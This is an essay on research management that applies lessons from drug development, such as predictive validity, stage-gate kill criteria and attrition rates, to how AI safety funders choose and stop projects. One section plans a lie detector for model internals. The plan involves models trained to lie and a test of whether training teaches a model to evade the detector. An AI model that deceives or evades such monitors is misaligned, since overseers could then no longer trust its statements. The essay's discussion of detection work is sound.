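Drug research became less productive while its tools improved, a trend known as Eroom's law. Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened because good tests become redundant once they lead to good drugs. Models of stomach acid secretion, for example, led companies to safe, effective drugs, which later became cheap generics and left little reason to look for more. Research then moved to diseases with poor models, and those models stayed in use because they never led to a cure. This hypothesis fits the high success rates of stomach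 acid drugs and the low success rates of cancer drugs, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody has measured how the average quality of tests changed over the decades.

### Adding test quality to a project's valuation

A company that calculates risk-adjusted net present value needs to know how often projects pass each stage. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, object that this pass rate combines decisions to continue good projects with decisions to continue bad ones. Two companies with the same costs and pass rates get the same valuation, even if one of them has much better tests.

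Their "tripartite" model separates three quantities:

- the result a trial actually gives, which includes sampling error
- the result it would give without that error
- the drug's true capacity to succeed technically and commercially

The first two determine the chance of passing the trial, and predictive validity is the correlation between the second and the third. In their example of a single trial, a candidate has a 39% chance of passing whatever the predictive validity, but a pass is better evidence of profitability when validity is higher. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a passing candidate 18% more likely to be profitable, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 1.5% more likely. The second gain is small because the trial is lenient. Only about 2% of candidates are good enough to be profitable, so even if a perfect test passed 39% of all candidates, a passing candidate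 would have less than a 6% chance of being profitable. A company with a better test needs to become more selective to get the full benefit.

Mellnik and Scannell also model a whole pipeline, from preclinical work to approval. A candidate starts with about a 5% chance of being profitable. If it passes all four stages, as 7.6% of candidates do, the chance rises to 38%. If the tests had no predictive validity, the same share would pass, but each would still have only a 5% chance of being profitable. Standard valuation gives both pipelines the same value unless an analyst adjusts the probabilities, and it offers no guidance on how large the adjustment should be.

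The model can also be used to estimate the value of a better test. If the test raises a drug's final chance of being profitable from 3% to 4%, and a profitable drug is worth $100 million, the improvement is worth $1 million for each drug that passes. Even without a sales figure, a safety funder could compare how much a better test or another project would raise its chance of eventually backing a method that works.

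### What the model leaves uncertain

Predictive validity is hard to measure even in drug research. Companies take only the candidates that score well into human trials, so they never learn how many of the rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues note that distinguishing confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 would take samples in the hundreds. Yet they estimate that this difference, across all the work before Phase I, could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate. By the time a field has enough approved drugs to check its tests, companies have less reason to do so.

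The size of these effects also depends on the distributions assumed. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, and the results were often but not always similar. Their conclusions apply to searches in which good candidates are rare, roughly one in ten or fewer. Scannell has a commercial interest, since his consultancy's clients have included firms that sell disease models. That does not affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to be cautious about the choice of historical examples.

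The assumption that errors are normally distributed may be too optimistic for safety research. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and is otherwise no better than average. A group of 100 candidates has a 10% chance of including one of these, which lowers the winner's expected value from 1.25 to about 1.13 at a correlation of 0.5. A group of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one, so the winner's expected value is close to zero. Beyond a certain point, testing more candidates makes the choice worse. A researcher who knows of the flaw can remove these candidates, but the flaw may only be discovered during the search.

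### Cheap ideas and weak measures

AI is reducing the work needed to come up with research ideas and run experiments, especially where success is easy to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

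METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, gives a more direct comparison. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The researchers measured success by running time, which was also the outcome that mattered, so the test had almost perfect predictive validity.

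AI progress is slower on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

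In the model, AI raises *N*, the number of ideas tried, much more readily than *ρ*, the correlation between a team's measure of success and real safety. If AI lets a safety team try 1,000 ideas instead of 100, the expected value of its top-scoring idea rises from 0.75 to 0.97 when *ρ* is 0.3. When *ρ* is 0.8, it rises from 2.01 to 2.59, a gain more than two and a half times as large. Nobody knows *ρ* for any measure of the safety of future systems, but if it is low, most of the benefit of trying more ideas is lost.

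Better measures also become more valuable as ideas get cheaper, because a team has more ideas to choose from. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to the expected value when the team has 100 ideas, and 0.32 when it has 1,000. A safety organization whose research costs are falling should therefore consider spending some of the savings on better measures, not just on more experiments. How much to spend depends on what it costs to raise the correlation, for which there are no good estimates.

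Without direction, researchers may do the opposite. Scannell and Bosley observe that throughput is easy to count and report to managers, while the validity of a test is an educated guess. Drug Target Review, a trade publication, reports Scannell's view that some early AI-based drug companies mainly automated poor models, choosing ones that suited machine learning better than they represented human disease. Safety researchers could similarly drift towards agendas with automatically scored benchmarks, whether or not the scores predict anything important. If developers tend to fix the problems they can measure well, the remaining problems will be those with poor measures.

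Drug companies have another reason to neglect tests. They can patent a compound, but much of the benefit of a better test goes to competitors. Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies share the cost of developing tests. A nonprofit safety funder doesn't have this problem, because it wants other organizations to use the tests it pays for.

A funder can roughly assess a measure before any outcomes are known. Scannell and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the model resembles the disease, whether the test resembles the treatment, whether the experiments are sound, and where the test's domain of validity ends. For a safety measure, the last question would include whether results on today's models carry over to much more capable ones. They also recommend that assessors estimate the correlation with a range, such as 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8), instead of scoring the test four out of five.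 For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set the criteria and then a week or two to assess each rodent model. That is much less time than the years of work a bad test could misdirect. Where possible, researchers should also try the test on cases whose answers they already know.

### Can volume improve the measures?

The case for more experiments is stronger if they lead to better measures as well as more candidates. Replicons gave drug researchers a more predictive test that they could also run on a large scale. Newer antibacterial screens use live bacteria and can handle very large numbers of compounds, so they may offer both advantages. In safety research, AI agents could run every proposed measure on many models, search for ways to cheat it and repeat the work whenever a new model appears. Much of this is the kind of well-specified work that AI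 already speeds up.

Large numbers of weak tests can also add up to a strong one. If *k* tests each have a correlation of *ρ* with the true value and a correlation of *c* with one another, the correlation of their average with the true value is

*ρ*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

If ten tests each have a correlation of 0.3 and their errors are independent, *c* is 0.09 and their average has a correlation of 0.71. If the tests share most of their flaws, so that *c* is 0.6, the average has a correlation of only 0.37, and adding more tests of the same kind would never raise it above 0.39. A few tests that fail for different reasons could therefore help much more than hundreds of AI-generated variations on one benchmark. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests that people still had to supply most of the new ideas for tests as of November 2026, although it reflects one organization's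 judgement and newer models may do better.

A funder can estimate *c* without waiting for outcomes, by running all the tests on the same set of safety methods and comparing the scores. It can't estimate *ρ* this way, because the scores may agree for reasons unrelated to safety.

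## Surveys of company practice: stage-gate reviews and fixed budget shares

Companies use the option to stop a project mainly at scheduled reviews. The best-known system is the stage-gate process, which divides a project into stages and puts a review, or gate, before each one. Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, coined the name in the late 1980s and described the method for managers in *Stage-gate systems* (1990).

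NASA was already using staged reviews in the 1960s, when it split large projects into phases and reviewed its contractors' work at the end of each. Reviewers mainly checked whether engineers had finished what they had promised. Cooper's gates added a business decision about whether the next stage was worth paying for, and involved marketing and manufacturing staff from the start.

### How the gates work

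Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes the current process for a major product. The company searches for ideas, then goes through five stages: a quick look at the concept, a detailed business case, development of a prototype, testing, and launch. Spending rises with each stage, so the company makes its largest commitments when it knows the most.

At each gate the team presents results it agreed to deliver to a group of senior managers, called gatekeepers, who control the staff and money for the next stage. The gatekeepers choose one of four decisions:

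- **Go:** the next stage gets a budget, staff and a date for its own gate.
- **Kill:** work and spending stop.
- **Hold:** the project is good enough, but the timing is wrong or better projects need the same people.
- **Recycle:** the team has not delivered what it promised and must try again.

Cooper's method divides the criteria into two kinds. "Must-meet" criteria are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product fits the company's strategy, and a single "no" can end the project. "Should-meet" criteria measure how attractive the project is. Gatekeepers score each one and add up the scores. Suppose there are six, each scored out of 10, and the pass mark is 36. A project with five scores of 8 and a zero for technical feasibility gets 40 and passes, even though it can't be built. Making feasibility a must-meet criterion prevents such a project from passing.

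A kill criterion is more specific than a score. It is a result, fixed in advance, that will stop the project. For example, a company might decide before Phase II to drop a blood-pressure pill if it lowers pressure by less than five points. Gatekeepers who rely on scores still have plenty to argue about after the results are in, but a kill criterion makes them settle most of the argument before anyone knows the results.

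### What the surveys found

Cooper reports that 88% of US firms that develop new products use stage-gate, as do about 54% of firms worldwide if similar processes are included. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as using stage-gate, a trademark held by Cooper and a company that sells stage-gate services. The 54% figure comes from a survey by the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body that has studied company practice five times since 1990. In *Best practices in new product development and innovation*, Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues report the 2021 round, which covered 651 companies in 37 countries. They put about a third of the companies in a "Best" group. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows what share of each method's users were in that group.

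| Process | Share of companies | Share of users in the "Best" group |
|---|---|---|
| No standard process | 11% | 19% |
| Informal process | 15% | 15% |
| Phase reviews by separate departments | 21% | 40% |
| Stage-gate with mixed teams | 37% | 37% |
| Agile (short, repeated cycles of work) | 16% | 47% |

Of the companies with any formal process, 40% were in the "Best" group, compared with 17% of those without one. But stage-gate users did no better than users of the other two formal processes. The survey is some evidence for having a formal process, but very little for using stage gates in particular.

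Even the first result is weak, because companies rated themselves. To count as "Best", a company had to give its new products above-average marks and place itself in the top third of its industry. Nearly half of all respondents placed themselves in the top third, and in the 2012 round 60% did. Size may also explain part of the link, because large departments have more need of a formal process and their companies were more often in the "Best" group. That group included 48% of companies with at least 250 product developers, compared with 23% of those with fewer than ten.

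The share of companies with a formal process rose from 55% in 1990 to 68% in 2012, but the share of new products that succeeded stayed close to 60%. The processes may still have helped. Companies may have attempted harder products, and the average number of ideas they needed for one success fell from 11 in 1990 to 7 in 2004. The samples also changed. The first round covered only PDMA members, and 62% of the 2021 respondents were in Europe.

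Cooper and Edgett (2012), in *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, looked more closely at the gates in a study of 211 businesses with median sales of $1 billion. Among the best performers, 85% had written criteria for continuing or killing projects, compared with about a quarter of the worst. These groups were small, however, as the published percentages imply about 20 businesses in the best group and 27 in the worst. The researchers sorted businesses by how they rated their own results, and some respondents managed the idea-to-launch process themselves. Cooper and Edgett also had a commercial interest in stage-gate.

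The unflattering answers are easier to believe. In about half of the businesses, gate meetings had become project updates that produced no decisions. About half also reported that gatekeepers often missed meetings and that meetings were often canceled. Only 37% of respondents said that gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. Many companies that report having a stage-gate process therefore schedule gate meetings but have no working way to stop a project.

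None of these surveys can show that gates cause success. A successful company can afford people to run reviews, and a manager who knows that the products sold well will probably remember the decisions as sound. The surveys also miss the projects that companies killed, so they can't show whether those projects should have been stopped. *Get fat fast* takes up this question for projects whose teams underestimate the workload at the start. Such a project will look late at its first gate even if the product is good, so a review that compares progress with the plan may stop good projects.

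### Novel projects and flexible gates

Strict gates may especially harm novel products. Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, argue that rigorous review criteria make a project inflexible, so the team stops learning from new information and the product does worse in the market. A team that won approval by promising certain features has to deliver them at the next gate, even if it has since found that customers want something else. This matters less for an improved version of an existing product, because the company knows in advance what a good result looks like. Their evidence is also correlational, so it shares some limits with the surveys that favor gates.

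Cooper has since made the process more flexible. In current versions, teams can build and test repeatedly within a stage and change the product's definition, and gatekeepers reassess the product's value as they learn more. Cooper's talk *The Evolution of StageGate* describes combining the process with agile and lean methods, which rely on short cycles and early feedback. Cooper and Edgett report that some firms send innovative projects through a shorter, three-stage version and judge them by mostly qualitative rather than financial criteria. Three-quarters of the best performers they surveyed said their process was flexible, about twice the proportion among the worst.

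These changes answer Sethi and Iqbal's objection but bring back Adner and Levinthal's, that a team with a movable goal never clearly fails. A company could keep both the flexibility and the option to stop by basing the kill criterion on the project's premise instead of its design. For example, it could let a team change every feature of a product but still stop the project if no group of customers will pay for anything like it.

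### Why projects survive their gates

Gates sometimes fail even where managers take them seriously. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the former mobile phone maker Sony Ericsson divided money among its projects. In the early stages, too little was known for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Later, better information was available, but managers were concentrating on finishing the product and did not update the case. When someone did revise it downward, senior managers paid the project more attention, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns at a second company.

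Drug companies have similar trouble stopping failing projects. In *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue that the main obstacles to stopping early are behavioral, cultural and organizational. Scientists are optimistic about their own projects and reluctant to give up work they have spent years on, and companies reward progress more than stopping. Targets for the number of drugs that reach the next stage add to the problem, because teams can meet them by advancing weak candidates.

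The proposed remedies include rewarding good decisions instead of good outcomes, counting a decision to stop developing an unmarketable drug as a success, and dropping the targets. A safety organization could adopt all of these now. Another remedy is to tell staff how their early decisions turned out, so that they don't repeat their mistakes. This requires knowing the eventual outcome, and a safety organization could offer only partial feedback, such as whether other researchers later reproduced a result.

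The problem may be worse in small organizations. McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's pipeline and the outsourcing of pharmaceutical innovation*, argue that a start-up with one drug is less willing than a large company to stop development. Its owners often hope to sell the start-up, so they have reason to play down the risks. This argument rests on incentives rather than measurement, but it applies equally well to a safety nonprofit built around one agenda, so a funder can't expect such a group to recommend its own closure.

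It may help to have someone new decide whether to stop a project. In an experiment by Barry Staw in the 1970s, people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. In Cooper and Edgett's study, 35% of businesses changed gatekeepers from gate to gate, mainly to match the managers' seniority to the money at stake. This also means that someone other than the person who approved a project can decide whether to stop it.

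A serious objection to stopping projects early is that doing so might have deprived the industry of some of its most successful drugs. *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?* ("Why is it so hard to terminate new drug projects?"), a Chinese commentary that ipsvirus (2015) posted on the paper by Peck and colleagues, makes this objection. By its account, statins failed in their first animal model, Prozac failed its first Phase II trial, and the first proton pump inhibitor to reach patients was too toxic. These examples are chosen with hindsight, because drugs that failed an early test and then every later one are forgotten.

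Both sides can be right. In the earlier worked example, a project has a 20% chance of working, and the first-stage test passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 such projects, the test rejects 60, including four that would have worked. Continuing with all 60 would cost 5,400 and bring in 1,600, so the sponsor should stop them despite losing those four. Continuing would pay off only if each success were worth more than 1,350 instead of 400. A safety funder who stops projects should expect some embarrassing mistakes, and shouldn't treat one as proof that the rule was wrong.

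### ARPA-E: stopping projects without sales figures

The closest test of whether gates can work outside a company is the US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology. ARPA-E has spent $4.21 billion on more than 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities that lobbies for the agency. Most public funders leave researchers alone after making a grant, but Congress told ARPA-E to set milestones and quickly "terminate or restructure projects" that miss them (quoted in Prysmian, 2022). Physics Today reports that program managers can end a stalled project at their own discretion.

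Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used the agency's internal data to study how its staff used their power to end projects or to expand or cut their budgets and timelines. Staff made changes often, most often to timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Projects with a reduced budget or a shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up a similar size.

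That last result could mean that staff cut the weaker projects, or that the cuts themselves did the damage. A team that loses half its budget midway may have nothing to publish, unlike a team that planned a small project from the start. The data can't fully separate these explanations. To find out how often its gate reviews wrongly stop projects, a funder would have to continue a few randomly chosen projects it would otherwise have stopped. A safety funder could afford to do this with small projects, but it could compare only their technical results, not their effect on safety.

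ARPA-E shows that a public agency can adjust and shrink ongoing projects long before they produce anything to sell. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues consider the ARPA model best suited to mission-oriented research on young technologies, in fields where the existing innovation system works poorly. Much safety research fits that description.

The main difference is that an energy project's milestone can be a physical quantity, such as how much energy a battery stores per kilogram, and everyone agrees that more is better. When a project misses a milestone, staff learn something about the final product. The agency can also eventually see how its projects do in the market. AAU counts nearly $15.2 billion in later private investment in ARPA-E projects, and researchers can debate whether its start-ups did better than others. A safety funder can copy ARPA-E's powers and its habit of using them, but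 its milestones would be much more weakly linked to the final aim.

### A gate plan for one safety agenda

The plan below is an illustration that no organization has adopted. The agenda is to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements which that activity represents as false. It assumes that lies leave a recognizable trace inside the model, and that the trace is similar enough across models for one method to find it.

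| Stage | Work | Effort | Gate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Write down how a detector would reduce risk and who would use it | 1 person for 1 month | Must-meet: a developer could realistically use it, and nobody else is already doing the same work |
| 2. Small models | Build a detector on small models that the team has trained to lie about certain topics | 2 people for 3 months | Go if it catches 80% of lies while flagging at most 1% of honest statements |
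| 3. Blind test | Try it on three larger models that a second team has prepared, without knowing where they lie | 4 people for 6 months | **Kill criterion:** it catches fewer than half of the lies in at least two of the three models, at the same false alarm rate |
| 4. Realistic use | A developer tries it on a current model, including after training that could teach the model to evade it | 6 people for 12 months | The developer adopts it or explains why not |

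The four stages need 103 person-months, of which the last takes 72. Stopping at the third gate therefore saves about 70% of the total.

The kill criterion needs enough data to be fair. If each model tells only 20 lies, a detector that catches 60% of lies on average has a 13% chance of catching fewer than half on any one model by bad luck. With 200 lies, the chance is well under 1%. A team can work out how many lies it needs before the test begins.

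If the detector fails, the fault may lie in the method, the models or the measure. If the method doesn't work, the funder should stop. The models may be at fault if training them to lie about a few topics only taught them to recite false sentences, without creating anything inside them that resembles deception. A detector that misses these recitations might still catch real deception in another system. The measure is at fault if the second team counted every false statement as a lie, because some of those statements are honest mistakes that the detector should not flag.

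These possibilities greatly weaken a negative result. Suppose that before the blind test, the funder gives the method a 30% chance of being good and, separately, gives the test a 60% chance of being sound, meaning that its models and measure are both sound. Suppose also that a good method fails 10% of the time in a sound test and 90% of the time in a faulty one, while a bad method fails 95% of the time in either. A failure then lowers the chance that the method is good from 30% to only 16%. If the funder had known that the test was sound, the chance would have fallen to 4%.

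The test is therefore worth checking first. The second team can ask each model the same questions in a setting that gives it no incentive to lie. If the model answers correctly there, its false answers elsewhere are probably not mistakes. Drug researchers do something similar in some antidepressant trials by giving one group of patients an established drug. If that drug also fails to beat the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new one.

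This check covers the measure much better than it covers the models. Nobody can yet confirm that a planted lie resembles a future system's deception, because there is no confirmed case of such deception to compare it with. A drug company's problem is easier. A Phase II trial can also fail because the dose or the patients were wrong, but the disease already exists, so the company can study it and test again.

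If a test was unsound, the gatekeepers could choose "recycle" instead of "kill", but then a team would have a reason to blame the test after every failure. The funder should decide beforehand which faults would justify a second attempt, and allow only one. If that also fails, the current version of the agenda ends even if doubts remain, and the team has to reapply with a new version. Some good methods will be lost this way. The kill criterion is still useful because it limits spending on an agenda that keeps failing tests, but it can't show that the agenda was worthless.

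### Fixed budget shares

Speculative projects tend to do badly at gates because they have little evidence to show. Companies can protect them by first dividing the budget among kinds of work, then ranking each project only against others of its kind. Cooper calls these divisions "strategic buckets". In *New Product Portfolio Management* (1999), Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt surveyed 205 companies and found that financial ranking was the most popular method, but that the best performers relied on it less and made more use of strategic methods, including buckets. The companies again rated their own performance.

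The best-known split is Google's 70-20-10, which Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, described publicly in 2005. It put 70% of effort into the core business of search and advertising, 20% into related products and 10% into entirely new ones. According to *How Google Works* (2014), by Schmidt and Jonathan Rosenberg, managers sorted the company's list of main projects, found that they already fell into roughly those proportions, and after some discussion made them the rule. The figures describe what one very profitable company was doing at the time. Google didn't test them against any alternative, so its growth isn't evidence that 10% was better than 5% or 25%.

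*Managing Your Innovation Portfolio* (2012), by Monitor Group consultants Bansi Nagji and Geoff Tuff, reported that industrial, technology and consumer goods companies that put 70% of their innovation effort into core work, 20% into related work and 10% into "transformational" work tended to have price-to-earnings ratios 10 to 20% higher than their peers. It also reported that long-term returns ran in roughly the reverse proportion, with 10% coming from core work, 20% from related work and 70% from transformational work. The article doesn't include the data behind either finding. It didn't treat the split as universal, and suggested that a technology company might put more into new areas and a maker of consumer goods less.

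If transformational work gets 10% of the money and earns 70% of the return, while core work gets 70% and earns 10%, a dollar of transformational work earns on average 49 times as much as a dollar of core work. A company that believed this should move money out of core work until the gap narrowed. The split makes sense only if the next transformational project would be far worse than the average one, or if core work keeps the company alive in ways not included in the return figures. Either may be true, but average returns aren't enough to tell.

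In the PDMA survey, companies in 2021 attributed an average of 23% of their profits from new products to radical innovations, 31% to significant ones and 46% to incremental ones. Even the "Best" group got only 30% from radical innovations. These shares are far below Nagji and Tuff's 70%, although the categories don't match exactly and Nagji and Tuff counted returns over a longer period. Of companies where radical work made up 21 to 50% of projects, 51% were in the "Best" group, compared with 27% where it made up 1 to 20%. This pattern would suggest a larger share for radical work than 10%, but successful companies can afford more of it, so the pattern doesn't establish the right share either.

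A related scheme sorts work by how mature a business is. In *The Alchemy of Growth* (1999), the McKinsey consultants Mehrdad Baghai, Stephen Coley and David White described three "horizons": defending today's core business, building emerging businesses, and creating options for the future. They argued that a company has to manage all three at once, because if it waits until its core business declines to look for a replacement, it will have none ready. They drew the scheme from companies that had grown for a long time, so their sample would leave out companies that managed all three horizons and failed anyway.

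Managers came to read the horizons as a timetable, with the third many years off. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argued in a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article that the horizons no longer correspond to lengths of time. Uber and Airbnb quickly disrupted established industries by combining existing technology with new business models, so a company that treated such ideas as distant would have reacted too late. A safety funder who sorts agendas by expected date would run a similar risk, because work meant for the next decade may be needed in two years if AI systems speed up the research or dangerous capabilities arrive sooner than expected.

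A large advantage of fixed shares for safety research is that they work without any endpoint. Suppose a funder has a budget of 100, and reviewers estimate that established agendas return 1.5 per unit of money and speculative ones 1.2. If the funder ranked all projects together, it would spend the whole budget on established work, for an expected return of 150. Reserving 20 for speculative work lowers the return to 144 if the estimates are right, but raises it to 180 if speculative work actually returns 3 per unit. The funder gives up 4% of the expected return to guard against its reviewers' errors. Fixed shares also mean that researchers on long projects don't have to make the same case for funding every year.

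A fixed share gives this protection only if the funder honors it when money is tight and work is put in the right category. Cooper and Edgett quote a technology chief whose company began measuring its divisions by the share of their revenue from new products. One division then counted "anything requiring an engineering drawing" as new. Researchers could relabel ordinary work as speculative just as easily, and a company could count routine product testing towards a pledge such as OpenAI's in 2023 of 20% of its computing power. Somebody outside the teams has to decide what belongs in each category.

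No rule of this kind can determine how large the share should be. In the example, reserving 20 is worthwhile only if speculative work returns more than 1.5, and nobody in safety research can measure that. Companies can at least compare the profits from each bucket after ten years and adjust. A safety funder might do better to divide the budget by premise instead of by how speculative the work seems, with separate shares for agendas that depend on future systems resembling today's and for agendas that don't. The funder would still have to judge the sizes, but no single mistaken premise could waste the whole budget.

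## Pipeline records: planning with attrition rates

Drug companies use records of what happened to thousands of earlier drugs to work out how many new ones to start. The calculation depends on attrition rates, the shares of projects that fail at each stage.

### Working backwards from an approval

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues published an influential model of this kind, using data from 13 large drug companies and internal figures from Eli Lilly. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the pass rates the model assumes for eight stages. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives newer rates for the human trials, from 10,954 programs in a database owned by the data company Citeline. Each program is one drug for one disease.

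A planner starts with the last stage. Regulators approved 91.8% of applications, so one approval takes 1 ÷ 0.918, or about 1.09 applications. Of the programs in Phase III, 55% passed, so 1.09 applications take 1.09 ÷ 0.55, or about 2 Phase III programs. Repeating this division for each earlier stage gives the numbers below.

| Stage | Pass rate, 2010 model | Projects entering per approval | Pass rate, 2014–2023 | Projects entering per approval |
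|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 80% | 24.3 | | |
| Choosing a lead compound | 75% | 19.4 | | |
| Improving it | 85% | 14.6 | | |
| Preclinical tests | 69% | 12.4 | | |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 | 47.3% | 15.0 |
| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 | 28.0% | 7.1 |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 | 55.0% | 2.0 |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 1.1 | 91.8% | 1.1 |

Multiplying the newer rates gives a likelihood of approval of 6.7%, which is the chance that a drug entering Phase I reaches the market. If the 2010 rates for the earlier stages still hold, a company must now start more than 40 projects for each approval.

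A company that wants two approvals a year therefore needs about 30 programs to enter Phase I every year. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the time from the first human trial to approval at 8 to 10 years, so programs entering Phase I now would produce drugs in the mid-2030s. A company that expects a shortage sooner has to buy drugs that other firms have already partly developed.

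These numbers are averages. If 15 independent programs each have a 6.7% chance of approval, there is still a 35% chance that all of them fail, and a company that wants a 90% chance of at least one approval needs 34 programs. *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* (Yu, 2012) modeled the stages before human trials and found that successes came in clusters, separated by stretches in which the department looked unproductive even though nothing about the simulated scientists had changed. Real programs are also not fully independent, and Conter and Ion (2025) find that approvals are becoming more correlated as companies increasingly pursue the same biological targets.

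Small portfolios are especially hard to plan. *Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty* covers vaccines for six diseases and estimates that taking all the candidates forward would cost $470 million and yield an average of 0.69 launches. That average falls to 0.51 if the assumed success probabilities are 10% lower and rises to 0.91 if they are 10% higher. Small errors compound because the planner multiplies the success probabilities of each stage together.

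### Which phase matters most for cost?

Combining Citeline's pass rates with the average costs per candidate from Sertkaya and colleagues gives about $106 million of Phase I spending per approval, $149 million for Phase II and $177 million for Phase III. Raising the Phase I pass rate by ten percentage points would save about $19 million per approval. The same gain in Phase II or Phase III would save about $67 million. Phase II trials cost less than Phase III trials, but the Phase II pass rate is so low that ten points is a large proportional improvement.

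Phase II becomes the phase where pass rates most affect the cost per approval once planners include the cost of capital, because money spent on early failures has been tied up for longer. Roland, Fox and Baker, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, apply the 2010 method to 14 large companies. Their typical company spends $2,629 million per approval. Raising its Phase II pass rate from the median to the best quartile saves $383 million, and lowering it to the worst quartile adds $821 million. For Phase III the figures are $276 million and $325 million, and for Phase I they are $246 million and $224 million. These figures also reflect how widely the 14 companies' pass rates differ in each phase.

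A higher overall success rate can even make drugs more expensive. Roland and colleagues, who are consultants at the health data company IQVIA, compare two ways for a company to improve from 11% to 12%:

| Policy | Pass rates, Phases I / II / III | Phase II programs per success | Phase III programs per success | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% / 38% / 65% | 4.0 | 1.5 | $2.8 billion |
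| Stricter in Phase I | 34% / 50% / 70% | 2.9 | 1.4 | $2.5 billion |
| More lenient in Phases I and II | 60% / 40% / 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 | $2.9 billion |

The lenient company looks better at first, because its early pass rates rise years before the extra Phase III failures appear.

A pass rate depends on a company's decisions as well as its drugs. According to Chancellor, the Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for early signs of effectiveness in Phase I and stop more drugs there. Pass rates in later phases also fell, although stricter selection should have raised them.

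A drug recorded as a failure may still be effective. *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development* assumes that a typical Phase II trial has only a 50% chance of detecting an effective treatment. If 25 of 100 treatments are effective and 5% of the ineffective ones pass by chance, about 84 fail, including 12 or 13 effective ones.

### Why published success rates differ

People in the industry usually quote a success rate of about 10%. This figure comes largely from *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), which used the same database that Chancellor later used. Two other estimates are higher. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced 41,040 development paths, and Schuhmacher and colleagues counted what went into and came out of the pipelines of 18 leading companies.

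| Records | What the researchers counted | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues, 2003–2011 | Each drug for each disease, multiplying phase pass rates | 10.4% |
| Hay and colleagues, 2003–2011 | Each drug's most advanced disease only | 15.3% |
| Same database, 2011–2020 | Each drug for each disease, multiplying phase pass rates | 7.9% |
| Chancellor, 2014–2023 | Each drug for each disease, multiplying phase pass rates | 6.7% |
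| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Each drug for each disease, multiplying phase pass rates | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | Each drug for each disease, following whole paths | 13.8% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2006–2022 | New drugs approved ÷ drugs tested, averaged over companies | 14.3% |

Much of the spread in success rates comes from whether they are counted by disease or by drug. Hay and colleagues give the example of an antibody that reaches Phase III for four cancers and wins approval for one. The success rate is 25% if counted by disease and 100% if counted by drug.

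Missing records explain why Wong and colleagues got two such different answers from the same data. If a drug has Phase I and Phase III trials on record but no Phase II trial, the usual method doesn't count it as having passed Phase II. Their "path-by-path" method assumes that it did, then calculates the share of completed paths that ended in approval, which doubles the estimate. The path-by-path method works only if the rest of the record is fairly complete, and they use the usual method when they study short periods.

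Schuhmacher and colleagues don't use phase rates. The companies they studied tested 2,092 drugs and won 274 approvals, a rate of 13.1%. The 14.3% figure is the average of the companies' separate rates, so small companies count as much as large ones. The sample is also favorable because it includes only firms that stayed successful throughout the period, and because large companies often buy drugs that have already survived some testing. Some of the approved drugs entered trials before 2006, and many that entered near 2022 have not had time to win approval.

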